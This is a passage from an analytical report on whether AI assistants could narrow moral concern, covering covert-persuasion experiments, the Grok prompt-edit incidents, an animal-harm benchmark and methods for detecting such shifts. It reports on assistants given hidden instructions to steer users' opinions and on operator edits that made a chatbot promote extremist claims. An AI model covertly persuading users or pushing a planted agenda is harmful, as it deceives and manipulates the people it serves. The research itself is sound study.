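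*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a subtler approach. The researchers built an assistant much like ChatGPT and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. They then paid the voters to have at least ten conversations a week with it, about anything they liked, for eight weeks. For some users, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. At the end, a chatbot openly challenged some of the other users' views of the same policy in a single conversation.

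Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 21-point shift is far larger than the effect of Serbian radio in Croatia, which won over a few per cent of its listeners. But the researchers measured the shift right after the conversation, whereas the radio study counted real votes.

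The assistant rarely had an opportunity to raise basic income. It mentioned the policy in 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added an economics news story and a list of suggested topics partway through to encourage such conversations. When the assistant did mention the policy, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

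The rarity of the covert arguments doesn't fully explain their small effect. Even among people who heard them, the estimated effect was only 0.068 SD. Users whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard its arguments more than twice as often as other users, but their views changed no more. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect built up gradually. The effect was about 0.1 SD among people who had given the assistant an opening within a day of the final survey, which may mean that most of it faded within days, but these users may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

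Users rated the covertly persuasive assistant as 0.12 SD more biased than the ordinary one and were 0.11 SD less inclined to keep using it. A company whose assistant pushed a view harder might change more minds per conversation but lose more customers.

Basic income is an economic policy, and the researchers chose it because most people have no firm opinion on it and it connects to everyday talk about jobs and money. Hostility to a particular group would be harder to introduce unnoticed. Immigration, for example, came up in only 0.3% of conversations, so a user who had ten conversations a week would mention it, on average, about three times in two years.

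A company could get around this by influencing people's general outlook instead of their view of one group. Its assistant could talk about every quarrel as though only the user's feelings counted, or about every animal as though it were an object, and it would have occasion to do so most days. Velez and colleagues also kept their instructions deliberately restrained and didn't retrain the underlying models, as a determined company might. In an earlier trial on the same platform, they paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that praised it. This shifted opinion by 0.17 SD, of which 0.10 SD remained three weeks later.

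The size of the shift in premise 4 therefore depends on whether people will discuss the subject at length. When people argue openly with an AI, their opinions can change a good deal for a few minutes and somewhat for a few weeks. They probably change very little when an AI slips a moral view into conversations about other things, at least if it does this one subject at a time. None of these experiments found a lasting fall in concern for anyone.

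Some people start such conversations themselves. In the last week of September 2026, about 6% of Americans' conversations with Anthropic's Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and his co-authors cite. They expect the people who raise politics with a chatbot to be mostly those who follow it closely, whose views tend to be the hardest to change.

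## From individual shifts to a lasting change in a population

A company that wanted to change a whole country's opinion could keep its assistant arguing for years instead of weeks. In the basic income experiment, eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 SD. If every eight weeks added the same amount and none of it faded, the shift would reach about 0.22 SD in a year. On the Moral Expansiveness Scale, a fall of that size would lower the average American's score by about 2.7 points, slightly more than Ruth loses by dropping refugees from her circle.

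### Whether small shifts add up

But persuasion usually fades. When Velez and colleagues had users discuss social media with an assistant that praised it, 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. If the fading continued at that rate, about a quarter of any shift would remain after eight weeks. New arguments would soon only replace what had faded, and the total would level off at 0.034 ÷ (1 − 0.26), or about 0.046 SD. The table compares this total with the totals under three other assumptions.

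| What happens to earlier shifts | Total after one year (SD) | Total after five years (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| They last in full | 0.22 | 1.1 |
| They fade to 60% and then last | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| They keep fading, with a quarter left after eight weeks | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| They last, but further arguments add nothing | 0.034 | 0.034 |

The evidence favours the last two rows, though not decisively. The weekly surveys showed no upward trend, but full accumulation would have added only about 0.004 SD a week, and each weekly estimate had a margin of error of 0.03 to 0.04. Stronger evidence comes from other experiments with follow-ups, such as those with AI "Republicans" and on antisemitic conspiracy theories, where the effects shrank. Fifty years later, Germans who went to school under the Nazis did still hold to what they had learned, but they had heard it throughout childhood from a state that silenced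 its critics.

Even a shift of 0.046 SD could matter when opinion is closely divided, because a narrow majority can be enough to change a law. If attitudes follow a bell curve and everybody moves equally, a shift of that size turns an even split into about 52 to 48, and a shift of 0.22 SD turns it into about 59 to 41.

Individual shifts add up to a change in a population only if people move in the same direction. The covert assistant argued against whatever each user already believed, so its effects on supporters and opponents of basic income would largely have cancelled out.

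### Many users, few models

Suppose a million people each ask a different friend whether refugees deserve help, and each friend moves the listener's view by 0.1 SD in a random direction. These shifts nearly cancel, so the average view typically moves by 0.0001 SD (0.1 divided by the square root of a million). If everyone instead asks the same AI model, and it moves them all in the same direction, the average moves by 0.1 SD. With four equally popular models, each moving all its users in one direction independently of the other models, the typical shift is 0.05 SD.

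Models, like friends, aren't really independent of one another. Friends share a culture and read the same news, and models learn from much of the same text. Models also seem to share some moral leanings. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that, in medical dilemmas, all 11 models tested put justice ahead of the other principles of medical ethics, and mostly took justice to mean equal shares. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) reports that models endorse helping everyone impartially more than ordinary people do, and strongly reject harming some people to benefit others. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reports that models' moral trade-offs mostly don't vary from country to country as people's do.

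If users absorbed these leanings, concern for distant people would probably widen. None of these studies tested whether users do.

### How models value lives

Models look less impartial when researchers ask them to trade lives in one country against lives in another. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) calculated exchange rates from many such choices and found that GPT-4o valued American lives well below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. An American who adopted this ranking would shift concern from compatriots to foreigners, the opposite of what JD Vance recommends.

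These rankings are not very stable. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same kind of choice, either with no writing task or while asking them to write a news article, school essay, Reddit post or video script. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was about 2.5 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, but in none of them without a writing task. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) also found that most of the models' choices between moral values gave weak or unstable rankings.

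*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) reports that models also differ from one another in the compensation they set for an hour's delay in different countries. Instability and disagreement make it less likely that models are pushing everyone towards the same ranking of nations, although the models could still lean the same way on average. For example, all five of Trhlik and colleagues' models favoured richer countries more when they had no writing task.

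### How models treat animals

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested what models would give up to spare an animal. Each model directed two tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or swerve, which usually used two units of fuel. One set of instructions said that the score would partly depend on acting morally, without defining this, and another did not mention morality.

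| Share of encounters in which the model drove over the animal | Told to act morally | Morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

All the models avoided rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls. Every model drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, and boars more often than pigs, which suggests they were partly protecting the farmer's property. Adding four lines about how the tractor worked weakened the effect of the moral instruction, raising the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 drove over animals from about 3% to 18%.

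The experiment was a game, and many kind people harm animals in video games. The neutral instructions also gave the models no reason to think anything mattered except corn and teamwork. The experiment is better evidence that an operator can switch a model's restraint on and off than that models are indifferent to real animals.

Still, models may share a bias against animals. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,003 statements that discriminate against animals. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) summarises the result as models recognising such statements but rarely condemning them. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) suggests one possible cause, which is that training models not to claim consciousness may also make them attribute less of a mind to other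 beings. Three small open models rated animals' minds at 4.04 out of 10 on average, compared with people's 6.25. When the researchers disabled the internal signal that makes the models refuse harmful requests, the rating rose to 5.59.

A child who asks one of these models whether fish feel pain might therefore get a more dismissive answer than a neighbour would give. No one has tested whether the child would then care less about fish, so this supports premise 3 only weakly. Models acting as agents could also harm animals without changing anyone's mind.

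### Owners and governments

Whoever runs a model can also choose its leanings. Someone changed Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, and the model then made unprompted claims about "white genocide" for a few hours. xAI said the change was unauthorised and broke its own policies, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Grok told a user that its creators had instructed it to raise the subject. Musk had earlier accused South African leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", according to SpaceDaily, but nobody has shown that he ordered the change.

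The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February. xAI published Grok's instructions after the May episode and promised round-the-clock monitoring. But in July Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", after xAI told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI then removed that instruction (NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025)).

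A newspaper owner who wants to vilify a minority needs reporters and editors to go along with it. At xAI, a single edit changed what a widely used assistant said about an ethnic group. Velez and colleagues doubt that a company can make an assistant both persuasive and undetected just by changing its instructions, but they accept that retraining the model might work better. Outsiders can also try to steer a chatbot by planting biased material where its web searches will find it.

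Hiding who controls an assistant matters mainly where users can leave or protest. China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023, and the app from the Chinese company DeepSeek has deflected questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. A government with this much control doesn't need to hide it, just as the Nazis didn't hide that they ran German radio. It can also narrow moral concern by withholding information, because people can't object to the persecution of a minority if they never hear about it. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible in countries where one authority controls the assistants, the schools and the news.

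### When models learn from their users

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe how opinions could harden without anyone steering them. Models learn opinions from people, repeat them to users, and learn again from what those users write. Suppose Ruth suspects that refugees commit more crime than other people. A model trained on messages like hers repeats this view to her, and she mistakes it for independent confirmation, in effect counting her own opinion twice. She then writes about it with more confidence, and the next model learns from what she wrote.

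In the mathematical version, *n* users and one AI try to estimate the same quantity, such as a crime rate. Each user has some noisy evidence and also hears the AI's estimate, which draws on every user's estimate. The AI gives each user's estimate a weight *a*, and each user gives the AI's a weight *b*, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. Everyone eventually reaches the truth unless *n* × *a* × *b* is greater than 1, in which case feedback between the users and the AI makes the group ever more certain of a false answer. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

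Qiu and colleagues point out that trust tends to fall as groups grow, so error may not be as close to inevitable as this condition suggests for an AI with 100 million users. If the AI gave each user a weight of 1/*n*, as in a simple average, the condition would become *b* > 1. Users would then have to trust the AI more than their own evidence, which is plausible for subjects they know little about, such as refugees they have never met.

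The researchers also simulated 100 people who kept consulting an AI authority that summarised their own views. On all four topics tested, the group converged near one extreme. But one small OpenAI model played every part, so the result may reflect that model's suggestibility more than people's.

Qiu and colleagues found mixed evidence from real users. They analysed about 838,000 conversations from a website that gave free access to ChatGPT's models. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages tended to turn downwards when the site switched to newer versions of a model. Over the whole year, though, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. Among the heaviest users, variety fell on all six measures after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. People may simply have used the new versions for different things,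 and Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

A society could lose variety by converging on kindness, so a loss of variety isn't the same as a loss of concern. The loop would help an early error last, which is relevant to premise 4, but it doesn't determine whether that error narrows or widens the circle.

### When a moral machine rewards selfish people

People may also come to rely on AI to behave well on their behalf. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, use game theory to show how this could make cooperative people rarer. In their model, two strangers can each cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both cheat, they get 1 each. If only one cheats, that person gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

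Selfish people always cheat. Conditional cooperators enjoy mutual cooperation enough to cooperate if they expect at least half of strangers to do the same. If conditional cooperators make up only 40% of the population and nobody can tell who is who, they cheat too, and everyone earns 1.

The model then adds a "moral AI" that acts for its user and cannot cheat. Everyone can see who uses it. In equilibrium, 70% of the conditional cooperators adopt it, and the other 30% cooperate whenever they meet one of its users. Selfish people cheat those users. Conditional cooperators now earn 1.31 on average and selfish people earn 2.12. Both groups do better than before, but selfish people gain more.

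Ao and Wu assume that types of people who earn more gradually become more common. In their model, use of the moral AI therefore reduces conditional cooperators to one in six people. At that point nobody finds the AI worth using, everyone cheats again, and the population is more selfish than it was before the AI was introduced.

The result depends heavily on users having to deal with everyone they meet. If users can turn away anyone without a moral AI, there is an equilibrium in which selfish people adopt one too, everybody earns 3, and cooperators stop declining. Other equilibria still favour selfish people. People in real markets can usually refuse a deal, and those markets also have reputations and courts, which the model leaves out.

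The model is not based on data, and nobody in it changes their mind. Its cooperators also care about mutual benefit, which is narrower than moral concern because it leaves out beings with nothing to trade, such as pigs. Ao and Wu cite a 2025 experiment by Nils Köbis and colleagues that comes closer to showing a change in behaviour. People requested more dishonesty from a machine when they could give it a general goal than when they had to specify each action. This suggests that delegation can make wrongdoing easier, though not that it makes people care less in the rest of their lives.

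### Locking values in

All these routes would matter more if a narrow circle could become permanent. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that this could happen through "value lock-in", in which one set of values prevails for an extremely long time. One of his examples is Confucianism, which competed with many rival schools in ancient China until the Han dynasty gave it official backing. It then dominated for most of the next two thousand years.

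Rulers die and their successors have different ideas, which limits how long one ruler's values stay in force. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove this limit. A regime could build its goals into AI systems, copy those systems exactly, and use them to suppress rivals indefinitely. He also thinks most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet. If the regime's values excluded some of them, or animals or conscious machines, from moral concern, no later abolitionists would help them, and the victims could far outnumber those of every past persecution.

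On this view, even a short contraction could be disastrous if it came at the wrong time. The recent surge in American opposition to immigration peaked in 2024 and soon reversed, but it could not have reversed if someone had permanently fixed the country's values at that peak.

History gives some reason to doubt MacAskill's argument that AI could make a regime's values last. The Nazis promised a thousand-year Reich, but it lasted twelve years. MacAskill can reply that they had no AI to enforce their wishes. But his argument needs AI systems that keep the same goals for centuries, and current models value things differently depending on whether the text is a news article or a video script, though future systems may be more consistent. Many philosophers also distrust arguments that multiply a small probability by an enormous number of future lives, because such arguments could justify neglecting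 almost anyone alive today, which would also narrow moral concern.

Lock-in is also a poor remedy for contraction. MacAskill opposes locking in today's moral circle, even to keep it from narrowing, because slave-owning societies were also confident in their values and ours may contain errors just as bad. He would rather keep many moral views in competition for as long as possible.

### What pushes back

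That competition still exists in most countries. People hear from friends, preachers and newspapers as well as chatbots, and the chatbots' own leanings might widen concern for people, even if not for animals.

Users can also switch assistants, but this safeguard works slowly. People using the covertly persuasive assistant said they were less inclined to keep using it, but they trusted it as much as other users trusted theirs and sent about as many messages during the eight weeks. Velez and colleagues also used a program that predicts which answers people prefer, and it scored the covertly persuasive replies 0.41 SD higher than openly persuasive ones. A company that persuades subtly over time might therefore lose few customers. Choice protects a country from a single owner's views, but it also lets someone who dislikes refugees pick an assistant that agrees with him.

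Distrust of AI also offers some protection. Velez and colleagues cite 2026 studies in which AI persuaded people less when it seemed politically biased, and a brief lesson about AI helped people resist persuasion. But distrust would presumably also make an assistant that argued for kindness less persuasive, so it would slow change in both directions. That counts against premise 4 more than it supports a wider moral circle.

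According to Ao and Wu, OpenAI and Anthropic publish some limits that users can't override, while xAI's policy puts more emphasis on user control. In its constitution, Anthropic also asks its Claude models to weigh the interests of non-human beings that matter morally. Yet in the harvest game, Claude Sonnet 5 ran over 99% of the animals in a run with no mention of morality and with step-by-step reasoning effectively off. Published values restrain a company mainly if outsiders can tell when its models depart from them.

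## How a narrowing of concern could be detected

When someone edited Grok in May 2025, users noticed because the chatbot brought up South Africa in answers about baseball. A subtler edit might have gone unnoticed, as might any effect on how people felt about the groups it described. Detecting such an effect means noticing that concern has fallen and then finding out whether AI caused the fall. A good poll could show that Americans care less about refugees than they did two years ago, but a war or an election campaign could also have caused the drop.

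A survey of the whole population has one advantage over an experiment that measures a chatbot's influence. It measures what remains of that influence after friends, sermons and rival chatbots have worked against it, which is what premise 5 is about.

### How many people to ask

Two surveys of different people will rarely give the same average, even if nobody's views have changed. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real shift (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance). With *n* people in each survey, the smallest shift they can detect at those rates is 2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. A measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant, and the real shift must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that threshold to be detected 80% of the time.

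Two waves of 1,500 people, each the size of a large national poll, can therefore detect a shift of about 0.10 SD, or a little over one point on the 90-point Moral Expansiveness Scale. The table shows how many people are needed to detect some of the shifts discussed earlier.

| Shift | Where it comes from | People needed in each wave |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 SD | A year of covert argument, if nothing fades | 320 |
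| 0.046 SD | A year of covert argument, if most of it fades | 7,400 |
| 0.034 SD | Eight weeks of covert argument | 13,600 |

A pair of ordinary polls would have only about a 15% chance of detecting the smallest of these. The figures are also for simple random samples. Real polls have to reweight their respondents to match the population, so they may need 50% more people.

Interviewing the same people twice requires fewer people, because stable differences between them cancel out. If their two scores correlate at .61, as they did over five weeks on the short version of the scale, the required sample falls from 13,600 to about 5,300. The correlation would probably be lower after a year, and some people would drop out. Another option is to interview 1,500 new people every month and compare whole years. With 18,000 people a year, the smallest detectable shift is about 0.03 SD.

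A large change in a small group may also barely move a national average. Suppose a tenth of the population uses an assistant that lowers its users' scores by 0.34 SD. The average falls by only 0.034 SD, which a poll of 1,500 would probably miss. But each wave would include about 150 of that assistant's users, and two groups of 150 are enough to detect a shift of 0.32 SD. Asking people which assistants they use would therefore help. However, researchers who check twenty groups will, on average, find one that seems to have shifted when none has.

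A change in the mix of people surveyed can look like a narrowing of concern, however large the sample is. PsyPost reports that, in an analysis of 3,201 American adults, liberals had larger moral circles than conservatives because they expressed more concern for marginalised people and the environment. If the gap were half a standard deviation, a survey in which conservatives replaced liberals in 7% of the sample would show a fall of 0.035 SD even if nobody had changed their mind. Pollsters can reduce this error by weighting people by how they voted at the last election, which, unlike their current party, a chatbot can't change.

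### How questions change the answers

Laham (2009) found in *Expanding the moral circle* that people draw larger moral circles when they decide whom to exclude than when they decide whom to include, presumably because they tend to leave doubtful cases where they started. A pollster who changed the question from exclusion to inclusion could therefore report a contraction that never happened.

Changing the order of the questions might also make concern appear to fall. Crimston and colleagues note that people who have just decided whether to exclude animals show more concern for human outgroups, so a survey that dropped its questions on animals could show a fall in concern for refugees even if it hadn't changed. In an experiment they describe, people asked to think of three beings for their moral circle reported larger circles than people given the harder task of thinking of fifteen.

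Keeping the questionnaire the same would solve these problems, but the words in it can change meaning. *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization* (Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, 2020) reports that Gallup asked Americans about "homosexual relations" until 2008 and then switched to "gay and lesbian relations". It also cites an experiment in which people were less supportive of "homosexual rights" than of "gay and lesbian rights". Some of the growth in acceptance that Gallup recorded around 2008 may therefore come from the new wording. Keeping the old wording would have understated the growth, because "homosexual" was becoming a more hostile word. It's safer to give each wording to a random half of the sample for a few years and measure the difference.

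The meaning of the points on a scale can also change over time. If "moderate moral concern" comes to sound more demanding, a respondent may lower her rating for refugees from 2 to 1 without caring any less about them. To check for this, researchers can ask respondents in each survey to rate how much concern for refugees is shown by an invented woman who gives them a twentieth of her income. Her description stays the same, so if her score changes, respondents are interpreting the scale differently.

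People also adjust their answers to what they think others will tolerate. Before the 2016 election, many more people supported an anti-immigration group when their choice was anonymous than when they thought a researcher might find out. A survey can measure this effect by having half its respondents answer an interviewer and half answer on a private screen. If the spoken answers become harsher over time while the private ones stay the same, the norm against voicing harsh views has weakened without a drop in personal concern.

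Some respondents to online surveys may now be chatbots. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that passed nearly all the standard checks for inattentive or automated respondents. If people who are paid per survey let such agents answer for them, a poll about moral concern would partly measure the output of language models. Pollsters who choose addresses at random and visit or write to people are better protected, but they pay far more per interview.

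### What people give up

Willingness to sacrifice is one of the four things that can contract, and questionnaires measure it badly. Crimston and colleagues found that people who scored higher on their scale volunteered more and were readier to put humanitarian concerns ahead of the national interest, but much of this was also self-reported. A better test, though the sum is small, would be to give every respondent $5 and let them keep it, or give some to a charity for refugees or one in their own town. This would also separate contraction from reallocation, because it would show whether people who give less to refugees keep the money or give it to the local charity instead.

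Real donations involve larger sacrifices, but records of them are harder to interpret. Researchers at Indiana University found that the share of American households giving to charity fell from about two-thirds in 2000 to about half in 2018, while total donations rose. The total alone would not have shown that millions of people had stopped giving. Some of them had less to give after the financial crisis, and a single earthquake or tax change can affect the figures more than any plausible change in concern.

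Taking in refugees is a much bigger commitment than donating, so a fall in the number of willing hosts would be a serious sign that concern had narrowed. But the number also depends on who is asking and on what terms. In 2022 the British government invited households to host Ukrainians and paid them £350 a month. A later appeal on behalf of other refugees, with no payment and higher rents, might get fewer offers from equally kind people.

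Foreign aid budgets measure what a government gives up, and officials can cut them without any change in public concern, so budgets, like laws, are evidence about a society's norms. Polls on support for aid are a closer measure of what the public wants, and they are more informative when the question includes a specific cost, such as $50 a year in extra tax.

### What politicians and newspapers write

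Pollsters have asked Americans about immigration only since the 1960s, but politicians have given speeches about it for much longer. In *Computational analysis of 140 years of US political speeches*, Card, Chang and colleagues (2022) searched 17 million congressional speeches from 1880 to 2020 and identified about 200,000 on immigration. Research assistants labelled several thousand passages as favourable, hostile or neutral, and a language model trained on those labels classified the rest.

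The tone was hostile on average until about 1940. It had become favourable by the early 1950s and peaked in the late 1960s, after which the parties diverged. By 2020 Democrats were more favourable than ever, while Republicans were about as hostile as the average member of Congress had been in the 1920s.

The model classified only 65% of passages correctly, though it mostly confused neutral passages with one of the other two kinds. Such mistakes matter less in an average of thousands of speeches, provided the model makes the same kinds of errors in every period. Card and colleagues tested this by training separate models on the earlier and later speeches, and both gave similar results for the years in between.

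They also looked for dehumanizing metaphors, including ones that a list of banned words would miss. They removed the word for immigrants from each sentence and had a language model estimate which words would fit the gap. In "the tendency of … to flock together", for example, animals fit well. A sentence's score rises with the probability of such words, which come from separate lists for animals, vermin, cargo, disease, floods and machines. Three of the researchers rated how well an animal would fit, and their ratings correlated with the model's at .73. On this measure, speakers used more dehumanizing language about Chinese immigrants than about European immigrants in the late nineteenth century, and more about Mexican immigrants than European ones in the past two decades.

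Speeches would have given poor warning of the immigration quotas that Congress imposed in its emergency act of 1921, because hostile speeches hadn't become more common beforehand. Congress had been hostile to immigration for four decades, and presidents had blocked its earlier bills. Speeches also reveal little about voters' opinions. The tone of legislators' speeches was only weakly correlated with opinion in their states, and in 2019, when Republicans in Congress were so negative about immigration, 77% of Americans told Gallup it was a good thing.

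Newspapers are closer to what the public reads. Mendelsohn and colleagues measured how The New York Times wrote about gay and transgender people from 1986 to 2015, using four signs of dehumanization: negative descriptions, denial of agency, moral disgust and comparison with vermin. To measure negative descriptions, their simplest method scored every word from 0 (unpleasant) to 1 (pleasant) and averaged the scores in each paragraph. Coverage became more positive overall, but some sympathetic paragraphs received low scores that could be mistaken for signs of contempt.

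| What the paragraph reported | Score | Why the score misleads |
|---|---|---|
| A student pleaded guilty to killing a gay man in an anti-gay attack | 0.364 | "Fatally" and "vicious" describe the crime, not the victim |
| Only two of seven politicians clearly supported gay marriage | 0.777 | "Supported" and "marriage" are pleasant words |
| A girl's friend couldn't visit her father's home because he was gay | 0.776 | "Father" and "mother" are pleasant words |

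A related method, which looks at the words that tend to appear near "gay", rated 1999 as one of the most negative years because of heavy coverage of the murder of Matthew Shepard, a gay student in Wyoming. If a newspaper's editors came to care more about a minority and so began reporting attacks on it, this method would wrongly show a decline in concern. Mendelsohn and colleagues also scored verbs by the attitude they imply, so that "A attacked B" counts against A and slightly in favour of B. This works better, but it rated a report that the Constitution "does not protect" gay relationships as favourable because it ignored "not". None of their methods separates a newspaper's own views from those of the people it quotes.

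The choice of label can distort the results here, as it can in polls. Over the thirty years, the words around "gay" became more positive, while the words around "homosexual" became slightly more negative. By 2013 the newspaper was using "homosexual" mainly for sexual activity, clinical uses and quotations. Tracking that word alone would have suggested that hostility was growing when acceptance was in fact increasing.

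AI also complicates detection, because nobody can tell how much of the text published since about 2023 came from a chatbot. If a senator's staff use one to draft speeches, and it avoids crude language, the speeches will sound gentler even if the senator's attitudes haven't changed. Hostile campaigns could also use AI to produce thousands of posts that look like public opinion. Transcripts of unscripted debate, radio phone-ins and court testimony are less likely to be affected, so it would be sensible to track them separately. The program that scores the text should also stay the same, because if researchers update it every year, they may measure changes in the program rather than in the text.

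### Laws and enforcement

Changes in the law are easy to date and directly affect the people who lose protection, so a monitor should track them. But they often come too late to serve as a warning, and they can come before any change in public feeling, as they did in Nazi Germany.

Enforcement can weaken without any change in the text of the law. One way to detect this is to compare the share of attacks on a minority that lead to a conviction with the share for similar attacks on other people. If only the share for attacks on the minority falls, protection has probably contracted.

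Counts of attacks depend on who reports them. The FBI first reported 7,262 hate crimes for 2021, apparently fewer than the year before. But many police forces, including New York City's, hadn't yet moved to its new reporting system, and the total rose to 10,840 when the FBI added data it had left out. Victims may also stop reporting attacks if they no longer expect the police to help, so a contraction of concern can lower the official figures.

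### Tracing a shift to AI

Random assignment gives the clearest evidence of cause. Researchers give some people an assistant or a ranked feed, withhold it from others and compare the two groups months later. Randomization should make the groups alike in everything else, including how much they hear about wars, recessions and elections. To detect an effect of 0.034 SD, researchers would need about 13,600 people in each group, more than most projects can manage. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge aimed to recruit about 15,000 people across its six groups and keep at most 12,000, according to Beknazar-Yuzbashev, and it ended up with fewer.

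Experiments that randomize individuals may also underestimate the effect. If an assistant makes Ruth's neighbours more hostile to refugees, she may pick up their hostility even if she is in the group without an assistant. Researchers could randomize whole schools or towns instead, but they would need even more participants, because people in the same town tend to think alike.

Companies can run much larger experiments, since they often test a new version on a random share of users before releasing it to everyone. Such a test could also measure moral concern if the company asked those users, and a comparison group, a few questions about strangers. With 100,000 respondents in each group, a company could detect a shift of about 0.013 SD. OpenAI could have added such questions when it tested its sycophantic update in 2025.

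Without a randomized experiment, researchers can use the timing of a launch to estimate a technology's effects. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages from 2004, and the economist Luca Braghieri and two colleagues estimated its effect on students' mental health by comparing colleges that had it with colleges that didn't yet. AI assistants now reach most countries at once, so fewer such comparisons are possible. Bans allow some comparisons. ChatGPT, for example, was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 after the privacy regulator objected to it, but four weeks is a short time for values to change, and Italians could bypass the block. Companies also choose where to launch, and they may choose places where attitudes are already changing.

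Researchers can follow the same panel of people for years to see whether heavy use of AI assistants comes before or after a fall in moral concern. People are bad at remembering how much they use an app, so participants would need to share their usage records, which EU law entitles them to request. Few experiments can study ordinary behaviour over such long periods. The design's weakness is that people choose their assistants. A man who is growing angrier about immigration may switch to a chatbot that agrees with him just before his survey answers change, which would make the chatbot look like the cause.

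Audits with test accounts examine the system instead of its users. An auditor sets up accounts that behave like different kinds of people, asks each assistant the same questions every week and records what the feeds show. This bears directly on premise 3 because it can show whether a system delivers messages that disparage a group. It's also probably the only method that would catch an edit like Grok's within hours. But test accounts lack real users' long history, so they may miss how an assistant answers someone who has used it for two years. They also can't show whether anyone believed the messages.

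### What researchers can see in 2026

Independent researchers have lost much of their access to social media data. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking what spread on its platforms (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access to Research Online*).

The EU's Digital Services Act is meant to restore some of it. The Act puts extra duties on platforms and search engines that at least a tenth of the EU's population uses each month (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). They must assess "systemic risks" from their services, pay for independent audits, offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling and give researchers data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The Act doesn't list a narrowing of moral concern as a risk, but it does list harm to fundamental rights and to civic discourse, and researchers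 could argue that hostility to minorities threatens both.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers researchers' access to data that anyone can see on a platform and, since October 2025, has also let vetted researchers request internal data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk on how this works by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Applicants must be free of commercial interests, meet strict security standards and file a separate application for each platform. Most applications go to the Irish regulator because most of the companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. Researchers have also asked for the results of platforms' own experiments on users, which would be ideal for tracing a shift to AI.

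In May 2026 a Commission official said that researchers had filed almost 50 requests for internal data under the scheme and that none had yet obtained any (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). Regulators still hadn't approved a request by the time of Weller's talk on 16 September. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this kind of access to study Google's AI summaries, but the group itself says only that it has made a request.

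Chatbots are only starting to come under these rules. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT would count as a very large search engine, with the extra duties applying by January 2027. The designation covers ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine think ordinary chat might count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess, but this is unsettled. Whether chat is covered matters a great deal for moral concern, because a person who complains to ChatGPT about his neighbours isn't searching the web. The right to public data won't help much with such conversations, since almost none of their content is public.

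AI developers publish some results themselves. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Anthropic had a model label the values that Claude expressed in about 308,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28% of the conversations and resisted them in 3%. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) classified more than a million conversations by topic and purpose, but not by the values in ChatGPT's answers.

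Anthropic's method could become a useful monitor if the company repeated it for every new model and let outsiders check the labels. The company would also have to record whom the values covered, because a label such as "fairness" or "compassion" doesn't show whether the chatbot's concern extended to foreigners or only to the person typing.

### A minimal monitoring design

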